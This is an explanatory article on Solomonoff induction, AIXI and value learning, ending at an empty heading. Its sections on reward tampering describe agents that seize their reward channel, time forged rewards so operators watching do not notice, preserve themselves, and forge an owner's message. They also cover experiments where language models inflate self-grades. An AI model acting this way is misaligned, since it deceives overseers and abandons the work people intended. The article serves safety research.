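# Solomonoff induction as a basis for an AI's values and rewards

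## Universal prediction and the reward-maximising agent AIXI, 1964 to 2005

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that the American researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, discards programs that new data contradict, and forecasts the next observation from those that remain. No computer can carry out the procedure exactly, so its interest is theoretical. With unlimited computation, it would learn to predict any sequence that a program could have generated, and its total error would be finite.

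In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff induction with decision theory, the mathematics of choosing actions by their expected results, to define AIXI, an idealised agent that learns about an unknown world while acting in it. At each step AIXI receives a numerical reward and chooses the actions it expects to yield the largest total reward over its lifetime. Much theoretical work on the safety of advanced AI starts from this model or reacts against it.

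### Programs as hypotheses

The theory addresses the problem of how probable each continuation of a sequence is, given its beginning. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) lists several examples, including predicting tomorrow's weather, finding the next term of 1, 4, 9, 16 in an intelligence test, and estimating the chance that the sun will not rise. The theory also applies to richer experience if it is encoded as bits. Arbital's introductory dialogue, *Solomonoff induction*, gives the example of a hypothetical robot with a camera that delivers 60 frames a second. The sequence is the stream of pixels, and predicting a sunrise means predicting the frames that the camera will record.

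Bayesian statistics supplies the procedure for learning from such a sequence. One lists hypotheses, gives each a prior weight, and after every observation reweights them by how well they predicted it. The procedure does not specify which hypotheses to list or what prior weights to give them. Solomonoff settled both by combining Epicurus's advice to keep every theory consistent with the evidence with Occam's preference for the simplest. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) uses a watch to explain why the first principle needs the second. A watch that reads one o'clock fits the hypothesis that it is one o'clock, but also the hypothesis that it is three and the watch is two hours slow. If all such hypotheses had equal weight, nobody could learn the time from a watch.

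In Solomonoff's theory a hypothesis is a program, and its simplicity is its length in bits. This length depends on the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs, but changing the machine alters the length of the shortest description of any object by at most a constant. The machine reads from an input tape and writes to an output tape, moving only forward on both, so it can never change a bit it has written. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) defines a program for the string x as the input the machine has read when it writes the last bit of x.

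Programs of this kind form a prefix-free code, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. This property keeps their total weight finite. If every string of n bits counted as a program with weight 2^(−n), the 2ⁿ strings of each length would contribute a total weight of one, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. Suppose instead that a fair coin fills the input tape of a machine with prefix-free programs. A program of length ℓ appears at the start of the tape with probability 2^(−ℓ), and no two programs can both appear there because neither is the beginning of the other. Their probabilities therefore add up to at most one.

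The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the machine, fed with these coin flips, prints a string that begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

Hutter also derives the formula by counting. He pads all programs to a common length L. A program of length ℓ that prints x has 2^(L−ℓ) completions, all of which also print x. There are 2^L strings of length L, so the program's share is 2^(−ℓ). Every padded string counts equally, in line with Epicurus, but short programs get the most weight because they have the most completions.

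A small example shows how the updating works. Suppose the sequence so far is 0101 and only three programs print it. Program A alternates for ever (010101…). Program B prints a 0 and one 1, then a 0 and two 1s, then a 0 and three 1s (010110111…). Program C prints 0101 and then only zeros (01010000…). The fifth bit turns out to be 0, which rules out program B.

| Program | Length in bits | Prior weight | Fifth bit | Share after 0101 | Share after 01010 |
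|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 8/64 | 0 | 8/11 (73%) | 8/9 (89%) |
| B | 5 | 2/64 | 1 | 2/11 (18%) | 0 |
| C | 6 | 1/64 | 0 | 1/11 (9%) | 1/9 (11%) |

Before the fifth bit arrives, M(0101) is 11/64 and the forecast for a 0 is 9/11, or 82%. The fifth bit is a 0, which eliminates B. A still has eight times the weight of C, because it is three bits shorter and each extra bit halves a program's starting weight. If the sixth bit is a 1, C is eliminated and A has all the weight. If it is a 0, all the weight goes to C, even though it is the longest of the three programs and started with the least weight.

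The shortest program that prints x contributes the largest term to the sum for M(x). The length of that program is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, K(x), which Andrey Kolmogorov proposed in 1965 as a measure of information. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a few words describe it. A typical record of a million coin flips has no description much shorter than itself. As a rule of thumb, M(x) is about 2^(−K(x)), the approximation given in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009).

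Programs A, B and C are deterministic, but the universal prior also covers chance. A program can describe a probability distribution and then sample from it, using the remaining bits of the input tape as coin flips. Hutter explains that this is why a sum over deterministic programs agrees, up to a constant factor, with a weighted mixture of all computable probability distributions. Some programs print x and then nothing more, so the probabilities of the possible next bits can add up to slightly less than one. Users of the theory either rescale the probabilities or accept the shortfall.

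### Why the total error is bounded

The central property of the universal prior is dominance. For every computable distribution μ and every string x,

M(x) ≥ c · 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x),

where c is a constant that depends on neither x nor μ. The reason lies in the coin flips. With a probability of about 2^(−K(μ)) they happen to spell out the shortest program for μ, and the machine's output then follows μ. Every other program can only add to the total. So M may assign the actual data a lower probability than the true distribution does, but only by a factor that depends on how long the truth takes to describe, and this factor does not grow as the data accumulate.

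If a program of ℓ bits generates a sequence, the probabilities the predictor gives to wrong bits add up to at most ℓ ln 2, or about 0.69ℓ, over the whole infinite sequence. At each step, the probability given to the correct next bit is the ratio of M for the longer string to M for the shorter one. Multiplying these ratios cancels the intermediate terms and leaves M of the whole string. This product is at least 2^(−ℓ), however long the string becomes, because the ℓ-bit program alone contributes that much. The product can stay above a fixed positive number only if its factors approach one, so the forecasts must approach certainty. The bound on the total follows because 1 − a is never more than −ln a, where a is the probability given to the correct bit.

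The three programs can be used to check the bound. If A is the true program, the wrong bit has probability 2/11 at the fifth step, 1/9 at the sixth and zero afterwards, for a total of about 0.29. The probabilities of the right bits multiply to 9/11 × 8/9 = 8/11, which is A's initial share, and the bound is −ln(8/11), or about 0.32.

If the predictor has to guess a single bit each time, it errs only where it gave the true bit a probability of a half or less. The number of mistakes is therefore at most twice the earlier sum, or about 1.4ℓ, the figure given in Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). For a sequence generated by a 1,000-bit program, the predictor makes at most about 1,400 wrong guesses, even if the sequence runs for billions of bits.

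For random sequences, one compares the forecast with the true probability, which the predictor does not know. Solomonoff proved the relevant theorem in 1978, 14 years after he published the theory, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives a version for binary sequences, in which the expected squared differences between the two probabilities, summed over all time steps, are at most ½ ln 2 · K(μ) plus a constant. The theorem requires only that the true distribution μ be computable. It need not be stationary, and its observations need not be independent.

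Researchers still derive new results from dominance. For any computable Bayesian model of a certain broad type, Troiani and Murfet constructed a single program that imitates the model's forecasts at every sample size. The universal prior's cumulative loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the data, therefore exceeds the model's by at most a constant.

These guarantees limit the total error but not when the errors occur. Hutter gives the example of a sequence that repeats one image whose complexity is a million bits. The total bound permits roughly a million errors, although anyone who had seen the image a few times would expect it again. A sharper bound counts only the information about the truth that past data do not already contain, and it limits future errors to a small constant.

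After n ones in a row, the universal prior gives a zero a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the number of bits needed to specify n, because a program that prints n ones and then a zero needs about that many bits. For most n this probability is below 1/n. It jumps at numbers with short descriptions, such as 2²⁰, and Hutter remarks that the predictor would give doomsday a higher probability on day 2²⁰ than on a comparable random day. The total bound limits how often such jumps can be large. But if a program matches all past data and departs from the pattern only at a later step, no amount of data before that step can lower its weight relative to the true program.

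### Uncomputability and what "approximate" can mean

Evaluating M(0101) requires knowing which programs eventually print 0101. However long a program has run without output, it may still print 0101 later, and no general procedure can decide whether it will. This is a form of the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 to be unsolvable.

M can still be approximated from below. An algorithm can run every program in rotation for longer and longer, adding a program's weight to a running total when it prints the string. The total climbs towards M(x), but one can never tell how much is missing. Forecasts are harder to approximate because each is a ratio of two such totals, so the estimate can move up or down. AIXI has the same difficulty. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes it as "only limit-computable", meaning that a calculation can settle on the right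 answer without any sign that it has done so.

"Approximate Solomonoff induction" therefore covers several different things. It can mean the running total above, stopped at some point. It can also mean a mixture over programs that limits their length or running time, or that gives less weight to slower programs, as speed priors do. Hutter also counts ordinary data compressors and the minimum description length principle, a statistical method that selects the model giving the shortest encoding of the data. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, argues that training a large neural network to predict internet text can be viewed as a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression. It adds that the gap between the theory and today's practice remains significant.

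None of these keeps the universal guarantee, and no computable predictor could. For any computable predictor, there is a program that runs the predictor and always outputs the bit to which the predictor gave the lower probability. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the predictor does no better than chance at any step, and usually does worse. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) notes that different computable approximations do not always converge with one another, and draws from this the related conclusion that the universal prior is unusable and that its usable substitutes lack its universality.

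Defenders answer that an ideal can be worth having even if it cannot be used directly. Arbital compares the theory with Claude Shannon's 1950 formula for perfect chess, which no machine could execute but which clarified the task of a chess program. Deep Blue beat the world champion 47 years later, using many further ideas. The comparison is fair as a point about defining the task. It gives much less support to using the ideal to infer how a particular computable system will behave, since two systems may both count as approximations and still make different predictions.

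### From prediction to action

In 2000, Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* extended the theory from a predictor, which only observes, to an agent whose outputs change what it observes. In cycle k, the agent takes an action aₖ, then the environment returns a percept xₖ, which consists of an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. Rewards lie between zero and some maximum, and in the simplest version the agent runs for a fixed number of cycles, m.

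Suppose for the moment that the agent knows the environment, in the sense that it knows the probability μ of each percept given the history h and the next action a. The best total reward it can expect from then on, V(h), obeys a recursion:

V(h) = max over a of Σ over x of μ(x | h, a) · [r(x) + V(h, a, x)]

with V equal to zero at the end of the agent's life. The agent averages over percepts, which it does not control, and maximises over actions, which it does, alternating between the two until the last cycle. Computer scientists know this as expectimax. The look-ahead is essential. In Hutter's example of an agent that earns a reward only when it wins a game of chess, maximising the next reward alone would make for a very bad player.

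For an unknown environment, Hutter replaced μ with a universal mixture. A hypothesis is now a program q that takes actions as input and prints percepts, and its weight is again 2^(−ℓ(q)). Programs that contradict the history drop out. Putting the mixture into the unrolled recursion gives the AIXI equation:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(xₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(xₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The brackets after each max and Σ contain the variable it ranges over. The last sum runs over all programs q that would output exactly the percepts in question in response to the agent's past and imagined actions. Read from right to left, the formula weights each possible future by the programs that would produce it, multiplies by the reward it contains, averages over percepts, and selects the action that leads to the highest result.

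A toy example shows the effect of the nested maxima. An agent can pull one of two levers in each cycle. Two programs are still consistent with the history, and in both the left lever always gives a reward of 0.4. The right lever always gives 0 in one program, which is 4 bits long, and always gives 1 in the other, which is 6 bits long, so the programs have 80% and 20% of the weight. A single pull of the right lever is worth 0.2 on average, and with one or two cycles left the agent chooses the left lever. With three cycles left, pulling only the left lever yields 1.2. Trying the right lever first yields a total of 3 with a probability of 20%. Otherwise it yields 0, and two pulls of the left lever then add a total of 0.8. The average is 1.24, so the agent tries the right lever. AIXI needs no separate bonus for curiosity, as Genewein and colleagues point out, because it explores exactly when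 doing so raises its expected total reward.

By construction, no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when environments are weighted by the universal prior. This result is exact but modest, because the prior used to evaluate AIXI is AIXI's own. Hutter offered support for the stronger claim that AIXI is "universally optimal", but established the weaker property of Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one.

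Pure prediction has a much stronger guarantee. The extra loss from not knowing the truth is at most 2 ln 2 · K(μ) + 2√(L · ln 2 · K(μ)), where L is the loss of a predictor that does know it, so the average extra loss per step shrinks to zero. Hutter notes that no comparable bound can hold for an agent that acts, because a wrong action can do permanent harm, whereas a wrong forecast doesn't change the later data. For example, an agent's first action might lead irrevocably either to steady reward or to none, with no evidence beforehand of which action leads where. Whatever the agent chooses, there is an equally simple environment in which that choice is wrong and it can never recover. The convergence theorem does carry over to AIXI's forecasts, but it covers only the percepts that follow the actions AIXI actually takes and guarantees nothing about the results of actions it never tries.

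AIXI is uncomputable because its prior is. Hutter also defined a bounded version, AIXItl, which performs at least as well, in a technical sense, as any agent whose program has at most l bits and runs for at most t steps per cycle. Its computation time is of the order of t · 2^l, and 2^l is about 10³⁰¹ even when l is only 1,000.

### The reward arrives as data

The AIXI equation does not describe what the reward is for. The reward is a number in the percept, and the environment program q prints it the same way it prints the observation. Hutter chose this deliberately. His 2000 paper, which calls the reward "credit", starts from the problem that designers do not know in advance what environment a system will operate in or what utility function it should maximise. Treating the unknown goal as part of the unknown environment lets one learning procedure handle both. Humans are also part of the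 environment, where they can give rewards and so, in the words of Hutter's 2003 exposition, "dictate what is good and what is wrong".

The agent starts with the instruction to maximise a sum of numbers and has to learn from experience what makes those numbers large. As Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI treats every computable reward function as a hypothesis, gives simpler ones more weight in advance, and updates on the rewards it receives. For example, a cleaning robot's supervisor might inspect a room each evening and type 1 if it is clean and 0 if it is not. After a hundred evenings, a program that computes the reward from the state of the floor would fit the history, and so would one that computes it from what the supervisor types. As long as the supervisor is accurate, the two programs make the same forecasts, and their relative weight depends only on their lengths. Their forecasts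 differ for actions that would change the typing without changing the floor, but the history contains no such action. A designer who sets up a reward therefore supplies evidence about a goal, and the agent's prior helps determine how it interprets that evidence.

AIXI uses the universal prior to predict what it will observe, including rewards, after each action it might take. From 2011 some proposals also used the prior to define what an AI should value. Designers supply data, such as a record of a person's behaviour, and specify the AI's goal through the simplest programs that reproduce the data. If the prior puts weight on the wrong programs, the agent's forecasts may be distorted, but later observations can often correct them. When the same error distorts the definition of the goal, the agent pursues the distorted goal and has no reason to treat the distortion as a mistake.

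## 2011: agents that take control of their own observations

In his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (pages 238 to 239), Hutter remarked that a clever enough agent could get more reward from the humans who teach it by manipulating them psychologically or threatening them. He thought any successful AI would cause this problem, not just AIXI. He added that where there are no humans to manipulate, AIXI might hack directly into its reward feedback. He expected it not to do so, because hacking was unlikely to help it survive in the long run, and he compared this restraint to most people's avoidance of hard drugs.

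Researchers call such hacking wireheading. The name goes back to experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which rats pressed a bar to send current through an electrode in the brain's reward centre, and neglected food to keep pressing. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that an artificial agent's reward is typically the output of a program running on a nearby machine, so the agent could change the program's code or overwrite its output. According to a reference entry, *Delusion Box*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and that its users could then no longer train it through that channel.

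### The delusion box

In 2011 Mark Ring, of the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, and Laurent Orseau, of AgroParisTech, formalized the problem mathematically in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They split the environment into an inner environment, which produces percepts as before, and a "delusion box", which each percept passes through before it reaches the agent. The box runs a small program d, written by the agent, that turns one percept into another. Every action therefore has two parts, the program for the box and an ordinary action in the inner environment. At the start, d leaves percepts unchanged. The box stands for any means by which an agent could control its own inputs, from covering a camera to reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

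Ring and Orseau then asked which kinds of agent would use the box. All their agents choose the action with the highest value according to one recursion, a generalised form of AIXI's:

V(h) = w(t, k) · u(h) + max over a of Σ over x of ρ(x | h, a) · V(h, a, x)

Here h is a history of length k, u(h) is its utility, and ρ is the agent's prior, updated on what it has seen. The weight w(t, k) is how much step k matters to an agent deciding at step t. The four agents differ only in u and w. In the table, m is the number of steps an agent looks ahead.

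| Agent | Utility u(h) | Weight w(t, k) | Value it maximises | Keeps using the box? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward | 1 up to step t + m, then 0 | Expected total reward up to step t + m | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations first meet the goal, otherwise 0 | 2^(t−k) | Expected value of 2^(−n), if the goal takes n steps | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for a correct forecast of the next percept, otherwise 0 | 1 up to step t + m, then 0 | Expected number of correct forecasts | Yes |
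| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | 1 at step t + m only | Minus the expected prior probability of the history at step t + m | No |

The reward-seeking agent, of which AIXI is a special case, programs the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence and r̄ the average reward it would get without using the box. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Not using it gives at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), assuming a perfect reward in any world without a box. The agent therefore prefers to use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is about 0.71 when r̄ is 0.6.

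The designers write the goal-seeking agent's goal into its utility function, but they define the goal in terms of observations, and the agent can make the box display those observations. Suppose that doing so takes three steps and that reaching the goal without the box takes ten. Each step of delay halves the value, so the box is worth trying if P exceeds 2^(−7), which is just under 1%.

The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to print something trivial, such as an endless row of zeros. A predictor makes more mistakes when the sequence it has to predict is more complex, and the real environment is far more complex than that. This agent and the goal-seeker must overwrite their observations, so they can no longer see the real environment. The reward-seeker overwrites only its reward, which is a single number, and still sees everything else.

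That difference weakens Hutter's comparison with drugs. People avoid hard drugs partly because the drugs ruin their health and judgement, but Ring and Orseau note that a reward-seeking agent with a forged reward can still reason and keeps its information about the world.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to leave the box alone. It tries to make its history as improbable as possible under its own prior, which amounts to ruling out as many environments as it can. In the earlier example, programs A, B and C have weights of 8/64, 2/64 and 1/64. A and C print a 0 next, and B prints a 1. If the agent watches the real bit, a 0 leaves a total weight of 9/64 and a 1 leaves 2/64, so the expected total is about 0.12. If it sets the box to always show a 0, it rules out none of the three programs, and the total stays at 11/64, or about 0.17. The agent therefore watches the real bit, because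 that gives the lower expected total.

Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" rather than theorems and support them with "arguments". Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, agrees that the arguments are not complete proofs. The result that the knowledge-seeker will not use the box consistently strictly applies only to a version that already knows the true environment. For the other agents, Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become confident that the box exists. AIXI may not explore that much, since it tries an action only when the expected total reward justifies it.

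### Horizon, discounting and the price of the box

How much exploration is needed depends on how much reward the agent gives up to set up the box and how far ahead it looks. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.6 per step by working without the box, and 1 per step with the box after one set-up step with no reward. Over 100 steps, it gets a total of 60 without the box and 99 with it.

Over n steps, honest work yields a total reward of 0.6n and the box yields n − 1, so the box is better over three or more steps. Over two steps, honest work yields 1.2 and the box yields 1. An agent that always looks two steps ahead would therefore work honestly for all 100 steps, although the box would yield more reward overall. If the set-up takes ten steps instead of one, the box looks better only to an agent that looks more than 25 steps ahead.

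Discounting has a similar effect. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before and there is no fixed end, honest work is worth 0.6/(1 − γ) and the box is worth γ/(1 − γ), so the agent takes the box if γ is above 0.6. If the box takes ten steps to set up, γ must be above about 0.95, and at γ = 0.99 even 50 steps of preparation are worthwhile. Designers could set γ low enough that the agent ignores the box, but it would then also neglect any task whose reward comes late.

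When an agent can seize the channel without an initial sacrifice, impatience gives no protection. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that seizing it yields more reward than honest work at every discount factor below one. The margin is at least 1 minus the best reward that honest work can earn, so if that reward is 0.6, the margin is at least 0.4. Their lemma assumes that tampering is always available and always gives the maximum reward.

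The agent doesn't need to be confident that the box exists, either. Suppose it can find out in one step and go back to honest work if there is no box. If P is the probability that the box exists, the expected reward over 100 steps is 99P + 59.4(1 − P) for trying and 60 for never trying, so trying is better if P is above about 1.5%. The earlier figure of 71% was a ceiling, calculated on assumptions that favour honest work as much as possible.

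### Why better prediction makes it worse

In pure prediction, a more accurate forecast is always welcome, but here it can make the agent behave worse. The agent does the work its designers intended when it gives the box a probability of 1%, but goes looking for the box at 2%. If the box exists, evidence and better reasoning raise the probability, and the agent eventually abandons its intended work. If it doesn't, they lower the probability, but a physical machine nearly always has some route to its own reward signal.

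Hibbard observes that the arguments hold for any probability distribution over histories, so the universal prior does not cause the incentive. But because the universal prior covers every computable reward function, its hypotheses include the true mechanism from the start.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the same change less formally. A simple agent may just associate high reward with doing what people ask. One that understands the world better can see that tampering would bring the maximum reward at every time step, even when it finds no way to satisfy a request. It can also foresee that its operators may object and that it will need electricity and spare parts. The paper concludes that such an agent would try to preserve itself and gain enough control to tamper safely.

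The threat of being caught can delay the forgery without preventing it. If the operators notice forged rewards after 20 steps and switch the agent off for good, seizing the channel at once yields only 20. But the agent can work honestly for 79 steps, spend one on the box and collect 20 forged rewards before its 100 steps are up. This earns it 67.4, compared with 60 for working honestly throughout. An agent that predicts its operators well would work honestly for most of its life, and watching it during that time would not warn them. It would earn even more if it could keep them from noticing the forgery.

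In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. They compared the reward-seeker with a "survival agent", whose utility is 1 as long as its code is intact and 0 otherwise. In a simplified case, where the only possible change to the code turns the agent into a "simpleton" that always sets the box to output zero, the two agents behave identically if they know the environment. Once the box guarantees the maximum reward, only a change to the code that operates the box can lower the reward-seeker's total. In this model the agent tampers first and is then concerned only with survival, whereas Hutter had expected a concern for survival to keep AIXI from tampering.

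### Two demonstrations

For several years these agents were studied only in theory. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, wrote that nobody had yet empirically investigated the behaviour of AIXI and its relatives. Their experiments used software from John Aslanides's master's thesis that runs small versions of the agents in a web browser.

The thesis, *AIXIjs* (2017), includes a wireheading demonstration. The agent searches a maze of tiles for a reward dispenser. In the standard set-up, the dispenser gives 100 points three times out of four, and the agent loses one point per move. The agent is a scaled-down AIXI that weighs a limited set of possible mazes instead of all programs and plans six steps ahead by sampling possible futures. For this demonstration, Aslanides added a blue tile that alters the agent's sensors so that every later percept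 carries a reward equal to the largest whole number JavaScript can safely handle, about 10¹⁶.

At first the agent searched for the dispenser as usual. When the blue tile came within six steps, the agent stopped searching and went straight to it. Afterwards it had no reason to do anything useful, because every action brought the same enormous reward.

The demonstration illustrates the incentive well, along with the role of the horizon, since the agent ignored the tile until it could plan far enough ahead to reach it. But it is weak evidence, because the agent did not have to discover the reward channel or work out how to seize it. The agent headed for the tile before ever stepping on it, so its model must already have included the tile's effect. The tile's reward was also about 10¹⁴ times the ordinary one, so any planner that maximised reward would have made the same choice.

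Africa and Ting tested the incentive on two trained language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which were small for 2025. The models did single-digit arithmetic, judged whether film reviews were positive, and wrote one-sentence news summaries. In the first of three conditions, the model graded its own answers and received the grade as its reward. In the second, it still graded its answers, but an external measure of quality set the reward. In the third, the reward was external and the model did no grading. When Llama's own grades set its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the third condition, its accuracy was about 0.20.

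Not all of this was wireheading, because the model overrated its summaries even when it had nothing to gain. Its self-grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not. The film reviews give a cleaner comparison, with a gap of about 0.20 when self-grades set the reward and roughly zero or less when they did not. The models needed no foresight, because the training method makes outputs more likely when they have brought above-average reward. A learner can therefore come to wirehead without any of the planning that Ring and Orseau's agents do, if its designers have given it a way to control its reward.

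### What the knowledge-seeking exception costs

Ring and Orseau concluded that the knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau developed it into a model "halfway between Solomonoff Induction and AIXI". The agent needs no teacher and receives no rewards, and its only aim is to explore its world optimally. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau explained that this aim resists tampering because the agent already knows any information it puts into the environment, so that information cannot surprise it. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function with this property.

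The first version also had a flaw, because it looked for improbable percepts and random noise is always improbable. Orseau admitted in the interview that the agent might watch a detuned television forever, and that one could well call this self-delusion. A delusion box with a built-in source of random numbers would presumably have the same effect. Aslanides reproduced the problem by placing a tile that emitted random percepts next to the starting position. Two agents that sought improbable percepts stayed to watch the tile and stopped exploring.

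Orseau et al. (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, fixed this by changing what counts as knowledge. The new agent values a percept by how much it reduces the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in, so it gains nothing from watching a source it already knows is random. They proved that the agent does not treat noise as information, that it avoids inescapable traps, and that it learns to predict the results of actions it does not take, something AIXI is not guaranteed to do. In Aslanides's maze, the new agent ignored the noisy tile. In a separate test, it visited nearly 99% of the reachable tiles within 200 steps.

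The repair makes the agent explore better, but it does not make the agent more useful to people. Its utility function does not refer to what people want, and they no longer have a reward channel for telling it. If it ran a hospital, it would learn a lot about disease but have no preference for curing it, and it would withhold a treatment if doing so taught it more than giving the treatment. With one of its models, Aslanides's knowledge-seeker wandered at random after finding the dispenser, because it had nothing left to learn and every action was therefore worth the same.

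The lack of a reward does not make such an agent harmless either. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that AIXI-style planning already contains a drive to reduce uncertainty, and that an agent with this drive acquires power even when doing so brings no immediate reward. Laboratories, instruments and energy all help an agent learn, so it could come into conflict with people who want to use them for something else.

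Ring and Orseau say the knowledge-seeker is the only one of the four agents that behaves as designed. By their standard this is true, because it keeps interacting with the real environment. But designers usually also want an agent to achieve something in that environment. Hibbard therefore set the knowledge-seeker aside as too specialised and looked for a way to prevent self-delusion in agents that serve human purposes. Daniel Dewey had proposed in the same year to replace the reward signal with a utility function.

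## From 2011: replacing the reward signal with a utility function

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) objects that reinforcement learning can produce only agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this is not a human goal. For example, people who reward a robot for cleaning a floor want a clean floor. Dewey proposes removing the reward from the agent's percepts. Instead, the designers write a utility function in advance, and the agent uses it to score the futures it could bring about.

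### Utility functions over histories

Dewey kept AIXI's way of forecasting and changed only what the agent maximises. In cycle k it chooses

aₖ = arg max over a of Σ over h of P(h | past, a) · U(h)

Here h is a complete history, from the first cycle to the last. P(h | past, a) is the probability of h if the agent takes action a now and keeps choosing by the same rule. AIXI is the special case in which U(h) is the sum of the rewards in h.

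In the cleaning robot example, AIXI would gain by seizing the supervisor's keyboard. Dewey's agent could have a utility function that ignores the keyboard and adds 1 for each evening the camera shows a clean floor. If seizing the keyboard took one evening out of 100, the agent's score would fall from 100 to 99.

The agent would not gain by rewriting its utility function either, because it evaluates that plan with its current function, and the plan leads to dirty floors. Hibbard proved in 2012 that such an agent will not change its utility function. The proof assumes that the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement, that it discounts the future at a constant rate, and that nothing in the environment can read or alter its program.

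But the designers have to supply a value for every possible history. With ten possible percepts per cycle, 100 cycles allow 10¹⁰⁰ percept sequences, so they need a general rule that also works for histories they never thought of. For example, the robot could hang a photograph of a clean floor in front of its camera. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent uses the delusion box for the same reason, since its goal also refers to observations, which the box lets it fake. Because U can depend on the agent's actions, the designers could subtract points for hanging up photographs, but the agent would still gain utility from any trick they had failed to list.

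Having a utility function guarantees nothing by itself, because every agent maximises some utility function of this type. Dewey proves this by defining U as 1 if every action in the history is the one the agent would take, and as 0 otherwise.

Dewey's second agent does not need its designers to settle on one utility function. They supply a pool of candidates and a rule, P(U | h), for how probable each candidate is after a given history. The agent chooses

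aₖ = arg max over a of Σ over h of P(h | past, a) · Σ over U of P(U | h) · U(h)

The LessWrong post *Value learners and wireheading* illustrates this agent with a drone that can bring its owner a sandwich at work or at home. Suppose the drone thinks it 60% likely that she wants it at work, and that delivery to the right place has a utility of 1. Flying straight to work has an expected utility of 0.6. If the drone phones her first, the delay reduces utility by 0.1, but it will then know where to go, so phoning has an expected utility of 0.9. The drone phones because the formula weights each future by the beliefs it would hold in that future, including what it would have learned from the call.

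This feature can also reward interference. Suppose the rule for P(U | h) treats the latest text message as proof of what the owner wants, and the drone can send one from her phone. If a headwind makes a correct delivery to work worth only 0.5, phoning her is worth 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.6, while sending a message that says "home" and flying there is worth 1. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when some types of value-learning agents have a motive to interfere, and described an "indifferent" agent that doesn't. A better rule would not count a message the drone wrote itself as evidence of the owner's wishes, but the designers have to supply that rule too.

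### Utility computed from a model of the world

Hibbard computed utility from the agent's model of the world to try to stop agents from deceiving their own sensors. He took the idea from human motives. For example, he cared about his dogs' happiness while they were out of sight in the kitchen, and he judged it from his mental model of where they were and what they were doing.

A model-based agent first spends a training period learning about its environment. It then adopts the single program q₀ that best explains the history, which is the program with the highest product of prior weight and probability of the history. From then on it computes utility as

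u(h) = Σ over z of P(z | h, q₀) · u(h, z)

where z is a possible history of the model's internal states. Hibbard used standard probabilistic models in place of arbitrary programs, so that a computer could evaluate the formula.

In one of his two worked examples, the environment contains a bit s that a coin flip resets every four steps. The agent scores 1 whenever its guess at one step matches s at the next, and it has a delusion box that can overwrite what its sensor shows. With the box off, it can predict s with certainty on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. With the box permanently on, it loses track of s and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box off. In general, such an agent benefits from accurate beliefs about the state of the world, which gives it a reason to leave its sensors unaltered. That reason disappears in a deterministic world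 once the agent has a perfect model, because it has nothing left to learn from its sensors.

The designers cannot write u(h, z) in full beforehand, because they do not know which variables the learned model will contain. Instead, they write a specification, which the agent matches to something in the model. In this example the specification is "the environment variable that is observed", and Hibbard matches it to s. But the model also contains a variable o for what the sensor shows. If the agent matched the specification to o, it could turn on the box, make the sensor display its own guess, and score 1 at every step. The good behaviour therefore depends on matching the specification to s, a step Hibbard left to unspecified algorithms.

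For a real agent, he imagined specifications such as "John Smith is healthy", with photographs and recordings to identify the person. He acknowledged that the agent might find no match, and that the method cannot work if designers know nothing about the environment. In his informal note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he answers the worry about inaccurate models by saying that they cause simpler disasters than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. That is a fair reply for models that forecast badly, but an agent can forecast very well with a model in which nothing clearly corresponds to John Smith's health.

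### Utility functions that inspect programs

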